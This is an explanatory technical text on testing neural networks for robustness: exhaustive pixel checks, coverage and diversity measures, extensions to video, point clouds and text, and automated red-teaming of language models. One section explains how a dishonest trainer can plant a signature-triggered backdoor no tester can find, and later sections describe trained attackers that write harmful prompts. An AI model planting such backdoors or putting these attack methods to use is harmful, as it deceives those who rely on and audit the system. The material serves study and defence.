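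Developers could also share gradients without sharing weights, by returning both the scores and their gradients for each of the auditor's queries. The auditor could then run σ-zero or GRS, but not a verifier, which requires the weights. To check the gradients, the auditor could raise a pixel slightly, query again, and see whether the scores change as predicted.

An auditor who gets neither could train a substitute network and attack that instead, hoping that the same pictures mislead the real one. Results vary widely. Croce and colleagues used one ImageNet network to design patches of 50 by 50 pixels, each meant to get any photograph classified as a chosen class, and tried them on another network. The better of two such methods succeeded 3.3% of the time, compared with 72.9% for the best version of Sparse-RS, which queried the real network up to 100,000 times. Ma and colleagues' false traffic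 signs also came from other networks, but they nearly always misled the cars. An auditor can therefore use a substitute to find failures to try on the real system, but should not take the substitute's robustness as an estimate of the real network's.

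## What the tests cover and what they miss

Even a proof that a photograph has no adversarial example in the search ball applies only to that photograph and to changes within the ball. A car's camera will take other photographs, with changes that fall outside the ball. A test can cover several different things, and the game-based search covers some of them much better than others.

| What a test can cover | What the game covers |
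|---|---|
| Changes around one photograph | a sample, or all of them if very few pixels may change |
| Kinds of change | making pixels lighter or darker |
| Features of the photograph | any feature, but some far more often than others |
| Photographs met in use | only those the tester supplies |
| The network's internal behaviour | nothing, because the tester sees only outputs |

Feature coverage is the easiest to measure because the program can count how often it changes each feature. If it makes 950 of its 1,000 changes around two keypoints on a brick wall, a tester can see from the count that the program has hardly tested the traffic light.

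### Checking every small change

In a dashboard photograph, it is quick to check every way of turning one pixel fully black or fully white, but impractical to check every way of doing this to three pixels. The table shows how long these checks would take for 1,000 photographs at 1,000 queries per second.

| Pixels changed | Altered pictures | Time for one photograph | Time for 1,000 photographs |
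|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25,088 | 25 seconds | 7 hours |
| 2 | 3.1 × 10^8 | 87 hours | 10 years |
| 3 | 2.6 × 10^12 | 83 years | 83,000 years |

A tester can find out whether changing one pixel is enough to change the network's classification by checking every one-pixel change, without using features or tree search. Guided search starts to matter at two pixels if there are many photographs, and at three pixels even if there is only one. That threshold also depends on image size. Checking all three-pixel changes takes about a week for a handwritten digit of 784 pixels, while checking the two-pixel changes alone takes 58 days for an ImageNet photograph of 50,176 pixels.

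The search by Wicker and colleagues took about 0.3 seconds per photograph, and the full one-pixel check took roughly 80 times as long. But the full check also shows how many pixels cause a failure and where they are. A photograph with 2,000 such pixels is more likely to fail because of a random speck than one with a single such pixel. The list of pixels would also help show whether SIFT is useful, because the tester could check whether the pixels that cause failures are closer to the keypoints than other pixels are. A sensible test would run the full check first and use the game only on the photographs that pass.

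Allowing more colours makes the one-pixel check longer. If each colour channel can be set only to its minimum or maximum, a pixel has eight possible colours and the check takes 100 seconds. If the pixel can take any of the 16.8 million colours in an ordinary image file, the check takes nearly seven years. A tester who reports that a network has no one-pixel failures should therefore state which colours they tried.

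### Lighting, rotation and weather

Some changes that a person would barely notice are far outside the search ball. Suppose every value in a dashboard photograph is 0.5, and a passing cloud lowers them all to 0.45. This changes all 37,632 dimensions, so the L2 distance is 0.05 × √37,632, or about 9.7. Turning one pixel from black to white moves the image a distance of only 1.73. A ball large enough to include the darker photograph would also include pictures with 31 pixels turned from black to white, and no search could cover them all.

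Rotation causes the same problem, because turning a picture by a few degrees changes a large share of its pixels. SIFT can find many of the same keypoints in a rotated picture, but the game never rotates pictures. Wu and colleagues note that their results hold for any distance metric and that a tester could use a measure of visual similarity instead. That would change which pictures count as close, but each move in their game would still alter a single dimension.

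Such changes are easier to test directly because they have few settings. A tester could rotate a photograph from −10 to 10 degrees in half-degree steps, which gives 41 angles, and combine each angle with 11 levels of brightness and 11 of contrast. Classifying the resulting 4,961 pictures takes five seconds. A network could still fail between the tested settings, for example at 3.2 degrees after classifying the picture correctly at 3 and 3.5. But the tester can use a much finer grid with three settings than with thousands of pixels.

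Rain, fog and snow are harder to reduce to a few settings. The tester needs real photographs of them or a program that can add them convincingly to images. If the tester uses a program, the network may fail because the simulated weather looks unrealistic.

### From the tested photographs to the road

Wu and colleagues call robustness around a single input "pointwise" and note that averaging it over the test data gives a property of the whole network. But the average doesn't show how much robustness varies between inputs. If half the photographs fail after one changed pixel and the other half after nine, the average is five, the same as if every photograph failed after five. The share of photographs that fail at each distance is more informative.

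The tester can also use that share to draw conclusions about untested photographs, if the tested ones are a random sample. Suppose a tester picks 1,000 photographs at random from a car's recordings, tries all 25,088 one-pixel changes on each, and finds no failure. By the same rule as for random draws from a search ball, we can be 95% confident that less than about 0.3% of the photographs in those recordings have such a failure. But if the car recorded only on dry days, the result gives no information about photographs taken in snow.

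A network can also fail on unaltered photographs. In *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026) warn that a test set made up only of adversarial examples may miss failures on ordinary but difficult inputs that no adversarial method can produce. They consider these failures at least as important as adversarial ones, unless the purpose of the test is security. The traffic-light network's reported accuracy, for example, implies that it misclassified about one unaltered photograph in ten.

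A tester therefore needs a way to judge whether a set of photographs is varied enough. Researchers have proposed some measures based on what happens inside the network and others based on the photographs alone.

### Neuron coverage

Software testers often measure how much of a program their tests have run. Statement coverage, for example, is the share of a program's statements that at least one test executes. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* describes neuron coverage as the equivalent for neural networks. In a network of ReLU neurons, it is the share of hidden neurons that at least one test switches on. If a network has four hidden neurons, and one photograph switches on the first and second while another switches on the second and third, the coverage is 75%.

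*DeepXplore* (2017) introduced neuron coverage together with a white-box tool for raising it. The tool uses the gradients of several networks trained for the same task to look for inputs that make the networks disagree and switch on as many neurons as possible. When two networks disagree, at least one must be wrong, so nobody has to label the input. The tool's inputs had 34.4% higher neuron coverage on average than the same number of random inputs, and 33.2% higher than adversarial examples. These results show that the tool is good at raising coverage, but they don't show whether higher coverage finds more faults.

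Neuron coverage can miss failures that depend on combinations of neurons. For example, a network might fail only when two particular neurons are on together. If one photograph switches on only the first neuron and another switches on only the second, both neurons are covered, but neither photograph tests the combination that fails. Twenty neurons have about a million possible combinations of on and off, and neuron coverage can reach 100% after a handful of them.

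Later criteria are stricter. One divides each neuron's output range into sections and counts how many sections the tests reach. Another counts the neurons that are among the most active in their layer during at least one test. Surprise coverage measures how much the network's internal response to each test differs from its responses to the training data.

*DeepCover*, a tool by Sun and others, adapts modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), a demanding criterion for testing safety-critical software. For each condition in a decision, MC/DC requires two tests that differ only in that condition and produce different decisions. If a program brakes when the light is red and the car is moving, one pair of tests changes only the colour of the light, and another changes only whether the car is moving. *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (2019) explains that *DeepCover* applies this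 idea to neurons in consecutive layers. The neurons in one layer are the conditions, and each neuron in the next layer is a decision that depends on them. Two layers of 100 neurons each have 200 neurons but 10,000 condition-decision pairs to cover.

*Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* also criticises black-box methods that search around an input, because they have no coverage criterion and ignore the network's internal logic. Both criticisms apply to the game. But testers need access to the network to measure white-box coverage criteria, and these criteria are useful only if they help to find faults.

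### Whether coverage tracks faults

In *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks through Test Case Diversity*, Aghababaeyan, Abdellatif and colleagues (2021) compared the coverage of test sets of unaltered pictures with the number of faults those sets revealed. Since a network may misclassify many pictures for the same reason, they grouped similar misclassified pictures into clusters and counted each cluster as one fault.

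To check this, they retrained two networks on 85% of the pictures in one cluster and tested them on the rest, and did this for ten clusters per network. The networks had misclassified all of these pictures before retraining. Afterwards, they correctly classified an average of 67% and 69% of the remaining pictures in the same cluster, but only 28% and 30% of those in other clusters. The pictures in a cluster seem to share a cause, although the clusters are not completely separate.

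They then drew 60 random test sets at each of five sizes, from 100 to 1,000 pictures, and calculated the rank correlation between coverage and faults. A rank correlation of 1 means test sets with higher coverage always reveal more faults, and 0 means there is no such relation. For four of the networks, the correlations for neuron coverage ranged from −0.22 to 0.29. Only two of these 20 correlations were statistically significant, and about one would be expected to be significant by chance. The stricter criteria were also inconsistent. On one network, the criterion that counts the most active neurons had a correlation of 0.36 with sets of 200 pictures but almost 0 with sets of 1,000.

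Earlier studies had found that coverage rose with the number of failures when the test sets included adversarial examples. One likely explanation is that adversarial changes produce unusual activity inside the network, which counts as new coverage. If so, coverage can help recognise adversarial examples but is little use for choosing which ordinary photographs to test. Kim and colleagues also cite experiments by Harel-Canada and others, in which raising neuron coverage could make the inputs less natural and coincide with finding fewer faults.

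A more recent measure, Neural Coverage (NLC), uses the spread of the neurons' outputs instead of on-off thresholds. For a single neuron, NLC is the variance of its outputs. Kim and colleagues show that NLC can fall when a tester adds tests. If two pictures give a neuron outputs of 10 and −10, the variance is 100. Adding two pictures with outputs of 5 and −5 reduces it to 62.5, although the larger set tests everything the smaller one did.

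NLC's designers suggested ignoring any test that lowers the value, but this makes the result depend on the order of the tests. If the pictures with outputs of 5 and −5 come first, the final value is 62.5, and if they come last, it is 100. When Kim and colleagues shuffled the same test sets 20 times, the lowest NLC was up to 4.22% below the highest on CIFAR-10 and up to 10.42% below on ImageNet. They also found that the last layer accounted for more than 89% of the total, so the measure hardly reflects the rest of the network.

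They argue more generally that a test set's coverage is different from its ability to find faults. A thousand adversarial examples made from one photograph reveal many failures but leave most ordinary photographs untested. A set of varied photographs that the network classifies correctly has wide coverage but reveals no failures.

Altered pictures from the game's unsuccessful plays may still help test later versions of a network. Kim and colleagues made 101 faulty versions of a CIFAR-10 network by seeding typical developer mistakes. The original test set exposed 44 of them, and pictures with adversarial changes too weak to alter the original network's answer exposed 46. The difference is too small to show that the altered pictures are better, but they can clearly expose faults. Kim and colleagues point out that such pictures are closer to the boundary between classes, where retraining may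 introduce new errors. A tester could save the altered pictures that came closest to a failure and run them again whenever the developer updates the network.

### Diversity of the test pictures

Aghababaeyan and colleagues also tested measures that use only the pictures. The best was geometric diversity. To calculate it, they pass each picture through VGG-16, a network trained on ImageNet, and record the activity in one of its later layers as a list of features. They scale every feature to between 0 and 1 and put the lists in the rows of a matrix V. The diversity of the set is then

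G = det(V · Vᵀ)

Diversity is the squared volume of the shape that the rows span. With two features, pictures at (1, 0) and (0, 1) have a diversity of 1. Pictures at (1, 0) and (0.9, 0.1) are much more alike and have a diversity of 0.01. Two identical pictures have a diversity of 0, so the tester has to remove duplicates. The set must also contain fewer pictures than features.

The correlation between geometric diversity and faults ranged from 0.25 to 0.39 across all 20 comparisons on the four networks for which neuron coverage did poorly. These correlations are more consistent than those for any of the coverage criteria, but they are still weak. A correlation of 0.39 accounts for about 15% of the variation in the ranking of the test sets, and 0.25 for about 6%.

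Aghababaeyan and colleagues define faults as clusters of similar misclassified pictures, so a more diverse test set might contain more faults simply because it contains more clusters of every kind. They tested this by clustering all the pictures, including those classified correctly. On two networks, the number of these clusters in a test set had no significant positive correlation with the number of faults, so this is unlikely to explain their result.

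Geometric diversity suits a black-box tester because it requires no labels and no queries to the network. Someone with 18,000 dashboard photographs and time to run the game on 1,000 could use it to avoid choosing hundreds of photographs of the same junction. But photographs selected for variety are not a random sample, so the 0.3% limit would not apply to them. Since both kinds of selection are useful, a tester could choose some of the 1,000 photographs at random and the rest for variety.

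The measure doesn't help in judging a search around one photograph. A copy with one altered pixel usually has almost the same features as the original, so hardly any volume separates them, even if the network under test puts the copy in a different class.

### Maps of input features

A single number for diversity does not show what kind of picture is missing. *DeepHyperion* (Zohdinasab, Gambi and colleagues, 2021) instead places test inputs on a map whose axes are features people can understand. For handwritten digits, one axis can be how bold the strokes are and the other how broken up they are. Each cell holds the input with those features that causes an error or comes closest to causing one.

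The tool represents each digit as a set of curves, so that a slightly changed digit still looks handwritten. It first places varied MNIST digits on the map. It then picks a filled cell at random, slightly changes the curves of the digit there, and finds the cell where the new digit belongs. The new digit's score is the network's confidence in the correct class minus its highest confidence in any wrong class, so a negative score means that the network misclassifies the digit. The new digit takes the cell if the cell is empty or holds a digit with a higher score. For a self-driving system, the tool changes the shape of a simulated road and measures how far the car strays from the centre of its lane.

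Zohdinasab and colleagues report that the tool found failures in many parts of the map, whereas earlier tools found them only in a narrow region. A developer can see from such a map, for example, that the network fails on thin, broken digits but not on bold ones.

The map's usefulness depends on how well its axes measure the intended features. Zohdinasab and colleagues had people choose the features and then looked for a formula to measure each one. The correlation between people's ratings and the formula was 0.90 for broken strokes and 0.67 for boldness, but only 0.05 for smoothness, so a map with the smoothness formula on one axis would be misleading. The method also needs a program that can generate realistic inputs, which is much harder to write for street photographs than for digits. And because the map grows as the search finds new inputs, it does not show what happens outside the range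 of feature values found so far.

A tester could use the map and the game together. For dashboard photographs, the map's axes might be the brightness of the scene and the size of the traffic light in pixels. The tester could fill each cell with real photographs and run the game on several from each. If changing one pixel is enough to change the network's classification for most small lights at night but for few large lights by day, the map shows where the network needs more training. An average over all the photographs would not show this.

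### Triggers that no search can find

All these methods assume that a tester could find a network's failures. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) prove in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that a dishonest trainer can hide failures from testers. In their example, a bank pays an outside company to train a network that approves or rejects loans. The company can hide a mechanism in the network that approves any application after a tiny change, such as to the last digits of the amount requested. Only someone with a secret key can work out what change to make.

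The mechanism uses a digital signature, which anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. The trainer builds into the network a check that treats part of every input as a message and another part as the signature for that message. If the signature is valid, the check overrides the network's answer. Otherwise the network behaves normally.

Changing 512 values in a dashboard photograph by at most one brightness step each could hide a 512-bit signature. The L2 distance would be no more than 0.09, far less than for turning one pixel from black to white, and nobody would see the change. If forging a signature takes about 2^128 attempts, a tester sending 1,000 queries per second would need around 10^28 years. Using the network's scores to guide the search would not help, because a picture with an almost valid signature gets the same scores as it would from the original network.

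Goldwasser and colleagues prove that no feasible amount of querying can find even one input on which the original and altered networks differ. The proof assumes that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. This is unproven, but most of modern cryptography depends on it. The result applies to any classifier, including one that had no adversarial examples before. After the change, every input has an adversarial example close by, and no tester without the key can find it.

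Inspecting the weights might reveal the signature check, since this version is not designed to hide it. Goldwasser and colleagues also describe backdoors that someone with the weights and the training data cannot detect, but only for two simple types of network built on random features. The trainer follows the standard procedure and tampers only with the random numbers. These proofs rely on stronger assumptions about how hard particular mathematical problems are, and they present them as a proof of concept. They leave open whether such a backdoor could survive the usual training by gradient descent.

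This result matters when the tester doesn't trust the trainer, because even an enormous number of queries without a failure cannot rule out a backdoor. It doesn't show that ordinary networks contain hidden triggers. The construction requires someone to plant a trigger on purpose, and cryptography doesn't hide the failures of honestly trained networks.

Randomized smoothing can disable a backdoor without finding it, but only if the noise is large compared with the change that triggers the backdoor. A trainer who knows how much noise to expect can design a backdoor that takes a larger change to trigger.

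An attacker who can only tamper with the training data has less power. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers backdoors that enter a network only through the labels of its training examples. If training on those examples teaches the network to recognise the trigger, a defender with as many labelled examples as the attacker used can reconstruct the trigger rule with the same training procedure. A rule too hard for the defender to learn is therefore also too hard for the attacker to install. In experiments on four language models, the attacker and the defender both succeeded with an easy secret rule, and both did no better than chance with a cryptographically hard one.

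This offers little help to a black-box tester, because the defender needs examples of inputs that set off the backdoor. Kaneko's result concerns working out the rule from such examples, not discovering that a backdoor exists.

### What a test report should state

The European Union's AI Act leaves most of these choices to developers. Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. It lists adversarial examples and poisoned training data among the threats that developers must address where appropriate, but sets no distance, number of queries or pass mark. The international standard ISO/IEC 24029-2 covers the use of formal methods to assess the robustness of neural networks. A developer can therefore claim to have tested for robustness after a very narrow test, and readers can judge the claim only if the report describes what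 the test covered.

The table lists what a report on the game should include, with invented figures for a traffic-light network.

| What to state | Example |
|---|---|
| Network | version and date, tested with its usual resizing and compression |
| Photographs | 1,000 drawn at random from 18,000, all taken in dry weather |
| Correct before any change | 912 |
| Permitted changes | pixels turned fully black or fully white |
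| Distance and limit | up to 10 changed pixels, counted as pixels |
| Checked completely | all 25,088 one-pixel changes to each of the 912 photographs |
| Searched | the photographs that passed, with SIFT features, 50,000 queries and five seeds each |
| Failures | 640 photographs at one pixel, 190 more at two to ten pixels |
| No failure found | 82 photographs |
| Not tested | rotation, lighting, rain, snow, hidden triggers |

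Complete checks and searches should be reported on separate lines because they support different claims. In this example, changing one pixel is enough to make the network fail on 70% of the photographs it had classified correctly. Since the photographs are a random sample, the figure for the whole collection is between about 67% and 73%, with 95% confidence. For the 82 photographs without a failure, the tester can rule out one-pixel changes to black or white. For changes of two to ten pixels, the tester can state only that 50,000 queries from each of five seeds found no failures.

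## Applying the method to video, text and language models

The game requires features, permitted changes, a distance and a test for failure, none of which has to involve pixels. Wu and colleagues note that their extended game can handle any classification task, as long as there is a way to divide the input dimensions into features. The table shows what each part becomes for other kinds of input.

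| Input | Features | Permitted change | Distance | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picture | groups of pixels | make a pixel lighter or darker | L0, L1, L2 or L∞ | the class changes |
| Video | motion between two frames | alter the motion at one point | L2 between motion patterns | the class changes |
| 3D point cloud | points that affect the network | remove a point | number of points removed | the class changes |
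| Text to classify | word positions | replace a word | distance between word vectors | the class changes |
| Question to a language model | topics | write a new question | none agreed | a judge rejects the answer |

Kwiatkowska and others at Oxford published versions of the method for video, point clouds and text in 2019 and 2020. Only the video version keeps the two-player game.

### Video

In *Robustness Guarantees for Deep Neural Networks on Videos*, Wu and Kwiatkowska (2019) take their features from optical flow, the apparent motion of each point between consecutive frames. A standard algorithm computes the flow from the frames without using the network. In a clip of someone juggling a football, the flow shows the moving ball and player but not the still background. Player I picks one flow, player II raises or lowers one value in it by τ, and the program applies the altered motion to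 the frames. The players cooperate, so the game is again a minimisation in two parts.

The tested network combined VGG16, which processes single frames, with a second network with memory for the sequence. For a clip of a hammer throw, the upper bound on the L2 distance to the nearest failure was 5,670.31 after 20 iterations, 107 times the lower bound of 52.95 reached after 1,000 iterations.

Wu and Kwiatkowska find the upper bound by following a gradient instead of using Monte Carlo tree search. They estimate the gradient by changing one pixel at a time and recording how much the flow, the network's internal features and its loss (a measure of error) each change. The internal features then cancel out:

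(change in loss / change in features) × (change in features / change in flow) = change in loss / change in flow

A tester who sees only the network's confidences could therefore compute the same gradient. The computation takes one query per pixel, or 50,176 queries for a 224-by-224 frame. Wu and Kwiatkowska needed about 30 minutes per frame.

The lower bound is harder to accept. Wu and Kwiatkowska call every change to the flows within 52.95 "absolutely safe". But a single flow of 224 by 224 points allows 100,352 first moves. In 1,000 iterations the search can check all of these but not all pairs of moves, so it can establish an L2 bound of at most √2 · τ. To reach 52.95, τ would have to be at least 37. The covering radius for one flow, 112τ, would then exceed 4,000 and leave no safe radius. The figures are consistent only if the program restricted the changes to a small part of the flow,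 in which case the guarantee covers only that part.

Measuring distance between flows causes another problem. Brightening a frame hardly changes its flow, which Wu and Kwiatkowska count as an advantage because the motion is the same. But the network receives the frames themselves, so a brighter video that it misclassifies could be at almost zero distance from the original.

For lighting, the method uses a different move that brightens every pixel of a frame at once. This avoids the difficulty the image game has with lighting, because each frame now requires one choice instead of tens of thousands. After ten iterations, the lower bound for the hammer throw was 548.68. If brightness runs from 0 to 255 and each pixel counts once, this equals brightening one frame by about 2.4 steps, too little for anyone to notice.

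### Point clouds

A laser scanner on a car records its surroundings as a cloud of points in space. In *Robustness of 3D Deep Learning in an Adversarial Setting*, Wicker and Kwiatkowska (2019) look for the smallest number of points whose removal makes a network misclassify an object. This is the safe-radius problem, but they do not frame it as a game. The problem matters in practice because real scans lose points whenever something blocks the view.

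Their program focuses on critical points, whose removal changes the network's internal summary of the object. In PointNet, a network that takes point clouds directly as input, only about 450 to 500 of an object's 2,048 points are critical. The program removes them one at a time, undoes any removal that raises the network's confidence in the right class, and finally restores any points it did not need to remove. The table compares this with removing points at random.

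| Network and data | Accuracy with all points | Random quarter removed | Chosen quarter removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| PointNet, household and other objects | 82.5% | 79.4% | 17.9% |
| PointNet, scans from a car | 73.0% | 72.5% | 49.5% |
| VoxNet, household and other objects | 76.1% | 60.9% | 0% |

VoxNet divides space into small cubes and records which are occupied. Testing by random removal would have made all three networks seem far more robust than they are. In one case, PointNet classified a man in a winter coat as a plant after the program removed 32 points.

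The program normally reads the critical points from inside the network, but it can also find them by removing each point in turn and checking whether the output changes. On the scans from a car, this black-box version reduced PointNet's accuracy by the same amount but took 24.3 seconds per object instead of 5.1.

Contrary to another claim by Wicker and Kwiatkowska, the program can miss the smallest failure even with unlimited time. Suppose removing either of two points alone raises the confidence in the right class, but removing both causes an error. The program rejects whichever removal it tries first, so it never reaches the error.

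### Text and word substitution

If each word in the six-word review "The film was surprisingly good fun" has three possible substitutes, the review has 4^6 − 1 = 4,095 altered versions. At 1,000 queries per second, a tester can check them all in about four seconds and find the smallest number of replacements that changes the network's answer. A 50-word review has 4^50 − 1 altered versions, or about 1.3 × 10^30, so a tester can exhaustively check only those with a few words replaced.

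| Words replaced | Six-word review | 50-word review | Time for the 50-word review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 | 150 | 0.15 seconds |
| 2 | 135 | 11,025 | 11 seconds |
| 3 | 540 | 529,200 | 9 minutes |
| 4 | 1,215 | 18.7 million | 5 hours |
| 5 | 1,458 | 515 million | 6 days |

The game carries over easily to text, with player I picking a word and player II picking its substitute. If replacing "good" with "decent" makes the network classify a review as negative, cooperating players finish one word away from the original review. A competing player I would pick a word like "the" instead, so the competitive game would mostly measure how little the network depends on such words.

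*Assessing Robustness of Text Classification through Maximal Safe Radius Computation* (La Malfa, Wu and colleagues, 2020) keeps the safe radius and the tree search but does not use players. It measures distance between word embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent words. Each level of the tree adds one more word to replace, and the search tests replacements by random play, drawing from up to 10,000 nearby words. A filter removes ungrammatical replacements.

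They score a branch by the largest drop in the network's confidence over 1,000 random trials. Using the average drop worked less well, because the many harmless replacements outweighed the few effective ones. The averages in the image game have the same weakness.

The table gives the share of texts for which the search changed the class, using a common set of embeddings called GloVe.

| Texts | One word replaced | Four words replaced |
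|---|---|---|
| Long film reviews (IMDB) | 39.7% | 57.5% |
| News summaries (AG News) | 22.4% | 37.0% |
| Short film reviews (SST) | 81.1% | 97.6% |
| Short news items (NEWS) | 96.5% | 97.3% |

These were small networks of types that predate today's language models. The texts differ in number of classes as well as length, so the table does not isolate the effect of length.

For the short film reviews, the published upper bounds for single words average 0.646 of the embedding's diameter, the largest distance between two points in it. This average mostly reflects how often the search failed, because words for which it found no successful replacement count as 1. The search succeeded for 37.4% of words, at an average distance of 0.054, and 0.374 × 0.054 + 0.626 × 1 = 0.646. The published average is about 92 times the average lower bound of 0.007, but where the search succeeded, the upper bound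 is typically only about eight times the lower bound.

La Malfa and colleagues compute the lower bounds with white-box verifiers. For some words in the long reviews, the bound is larger than the whole embedding, which proves that no replacement of that word can change the class. For one short text, a black-box tester can check whether any single-word replacement changes the class by trying them all. A text of 25 words and the GloVe vocabulary of about 400,000 words give ten million replacements, which take less than three hours to test.

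### When a small change alters the meaning

A small change to an image usually doesn't change the correct answer, but a small change to a text may. GloVe embeddings place "good" and "bad" close together because the words occur in similar contexts. A search limited to nearby embeddings can therefore reverse the meaning of a review and report the network's correct new answer as a failure.

Some of La Malfa and colleagues' examples have this problem. In one positive review, replacing "many" with "worst" changed the network's classification to "negative", which may well be correct. Replacing "art" with "graffiti" in "this is art paying homage to art" is a more convincing example, because the review still sounds favourable.

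One remedy, called counter-fitting, adjusts the embedding to bring synonyms together and move opposites apart. It increased the lower bounds by up to a factor of two in small embeddings but helped less in large ones. La Malfa and colleagues acknowledge that judging whether two phrases mean the same thing also requires their context, which a distance between single words does not capture.

Distance is even harder to define for questions to a language model, because changing one digit in a sum changes the right answer, and two questions with no words in common can mean the same thing. Without an agreed distance between prompts, a tester cannot define a search ball or a safe radius. The tester can still look for failures, but needs a right answer for each new question, because the answer to the original question no longer serves as the standard.

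### Tree search for language-model failures

*ProbeLLM* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) builds a tree in which each node contains a question, its correct answer, the tested model's reply and a verdict. An incorrect reply earns a reward of 1 and a correct reply earns 0. The search uses these rewards much as the image game does. At the top of the tree, the program chooses between looking for a new topic and varying an existing question. A second language model writes the questions and can run code or search the web to work out the answers.

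Choosing a topic and then a question resembles the two players' moves, but there is no distance to minimise. The tester receives recurring failure patterns instead of the closest failure. To find these patterns, the program groups similar failures and has a language model describe each group. The program also gives the language model similar questions that the tested model answered correctly, which helps keep the descriptions from being too broad.

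The search used starting questions from five public benchmarks and tested 12 models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3.2. All 12 are older than the leading models of late 2026. The tested models failed 31–90% of the generated questions, depending on the model and benchmark. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, failed 71–90%, compared with 38–67% when tested with AutoDetect, an earlier tool for finding weaknesses. The average test cost less than ten cents.

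These percentages do not measure how often a model is wrong in ordinary use, because the search is designed to return to subjects where the model has failed.

The evidence on patterns is mixed. Models with higher failure rates tended to have more groups of failures (a correlation of 0.864), and Huang and colleagues conclude that the number of groups measures how varied the failures are. But the number could also rise because the program has more failures to sort. The results for DeepSeek-V3.2 are better evidence because the totals are similar. The 108 grouped failures from the search formed ten groups, while the 121 from existing benchmarks formed four. However, between 32% and 51% of failures fitted no group on the five models for which the researchers report this figure.

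Other recent work applies adaptive search to red teaming, which means trying to provoke harmful or forbidden behaviour to find weaknesses. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) treats this as a search that has a fixed number of queries and must meet requirements for diversity and coverage. These requirements replace the ball around one input as the limit on the search.

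*CART* (2026) uses separate roles for writing tests, answering them and judging the answers, and each result influences the next test. It found more failures than a fixed set of prompts on every model with an available comparison. The difference was largest for agents, systems that take actions such as calling other software. An agent can do harm through those actions even if its final answer looks harmless, so the judge has to examine the record of what the agent did. According to the paper, these results do not estimate failure rates in real use.

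### Judges that err and answers that vary

A program can compare an image classifier's two labels directly, but a language model's reply has to be interpreted because it may be correct in unexpected words. ProbeLLM uses GPT-5.2 to compare each reply with the reference answer. Huang and colleagues report that human evaluation supported the quality of the questions and the reliability of GPT-5.2's judgments.

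Even a fairly accurate judge can produce many false failures when real ones are rare. Suppose a model answers 950 of 1,000 questions correctly, and the judge rejects 3% of correct answers and accepts 10% of wrong ones. The judge reports about 45 real failures and 28 or 29 false ones, so about 39% of the reported failures are false.

Tree search can compound the judge's errors. If the judge keeps rejecting correct answers on one subject, the program records a high failure rate there and tests more questions of the same kind. The tester may end up with a large, consistent group of failures caused by the judge. An error in the reference answers has the same effect. Checking a few failures from every group by hand would catch many of these cases, and a judge from another developer would help if it makes different mistakes.

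Language models also usually choose their words partly at random, so a model can answer the same question correctly once and incorrectly the next time. ProbeLLM's tree stores one reply per question. Suppose a model has a 2% chance of failing each of 1,000 questions. One pass would produce about 20 failures, but if the tester asked those 20 questions again, the model would most likely answer all of them correctly.

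A rate therefore describes a failure better than a yes or no. By the 3/m rule, 30 correct answers in a row put the failure rate for that question below about 10%, with 95% confidence. Repeating every question 30 times would use up most budgets. Repeating only the reported failures takes fewer queries, but it misses failures on questions that the model happened to answer correctly the first time.

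### Training an attacker and a defender together

In the image game, both players alter the input and the network stays the same. Some recent work makes the language model itself a player. In *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) train an attacker to write prompts and a defender to answer them. A reward model, which is a network trained to rate answers, gives each exchange a score r between −1 and 1. The attacker wants a low score and the defender a high one:

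min over attackers · max over defenders · E[r(prompt, answer)]

They count an answer as safe if it scores at least 0. They prove that the defender answers every prompt safely if training reaches an equilibrium, where neither side can gain by changing its strategy alone. The proof assumes that a refusal always scores 0, so the defender can guarantee an average of at least 0. If some prompt led to a negative score, the attacker would switch to it and push the average below 0, which contradicts the guarantee.

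The score comes from the reward model, so an answer that it wrongly rates as safe also satisfies the theorem. The objective is also an average, so a defender that gave safe answers to a prompt nine times in ten, each scoring 1, and an unsafe answer the other time, scoring −1, would still average 0.8. Liu and colleagues accept that training is unlikely to reach an exact equilibrium.

In practice, a single model plays both attacker and defender, and training includes harmless requests so that the defender cannot win by refusing everything. On five models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, the attacks were 17.8% more varied than those of an attacker trained against a fixed defender. The attacker trained against a fixed defender settled on a few patterns, so a tester who trains an attacker against a finished model may find many examples of a few weaknesses and miss the rest. Joint training also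 reduced the success rate of attacks by up to 95% in models that had already received safety training.

*Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) argues against both using a single model for the two roles and giving those roles exactly opposed rewards. A single model may refuse to write attacks because of its safety training. The paper instead trains two separate models and gives each its own goal, because an attacker's aims are not simply the reverse of a defender's. This may be more realistic, but the proof above no longer applies, since an attacker with other goals might have no reason to switch to the prompt with the lowest score.

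### What could replace SIFT

Optical flow for video, like SIFT for images, extracts features without using the tested network. For text, GloVe embeddings are trained on general writing, independently of the classifier, but some of La Malfa and colleagues' experiments used embeddings trained together with the classifier. The critical points in a point cloud depend entirely on the tested network, so they are closer to grey-box saliency.

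The nearest equivalent to SIFT's keypoints for language models is ProbeLLM's map of topics. A separate embedding model places the questions on the map, the program divides them into groups, and the question writer has to propose something unlike a typical question from each group. None of this requires access to the tested model's weights. But the question writer is only partly independent of the tested model, because it is also a language model, probably trained on much of the same text, and both may overlook the same subjects. When one model plays both attacker and defender, there is no independence at all. The question writer can also propose different topics on each run, while SIFT returns the same keypoints.

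A tester can reuse more of the original method on models that answer questions about pictures. The tester can keep the question fixed, find SIFT keypoints in the picture and measure distance in pixels as before. If the question has only a few possible answers, such as "red" or "green" for a traffic light, the program can compare answers directly without a judge, but it should still repeat each query.
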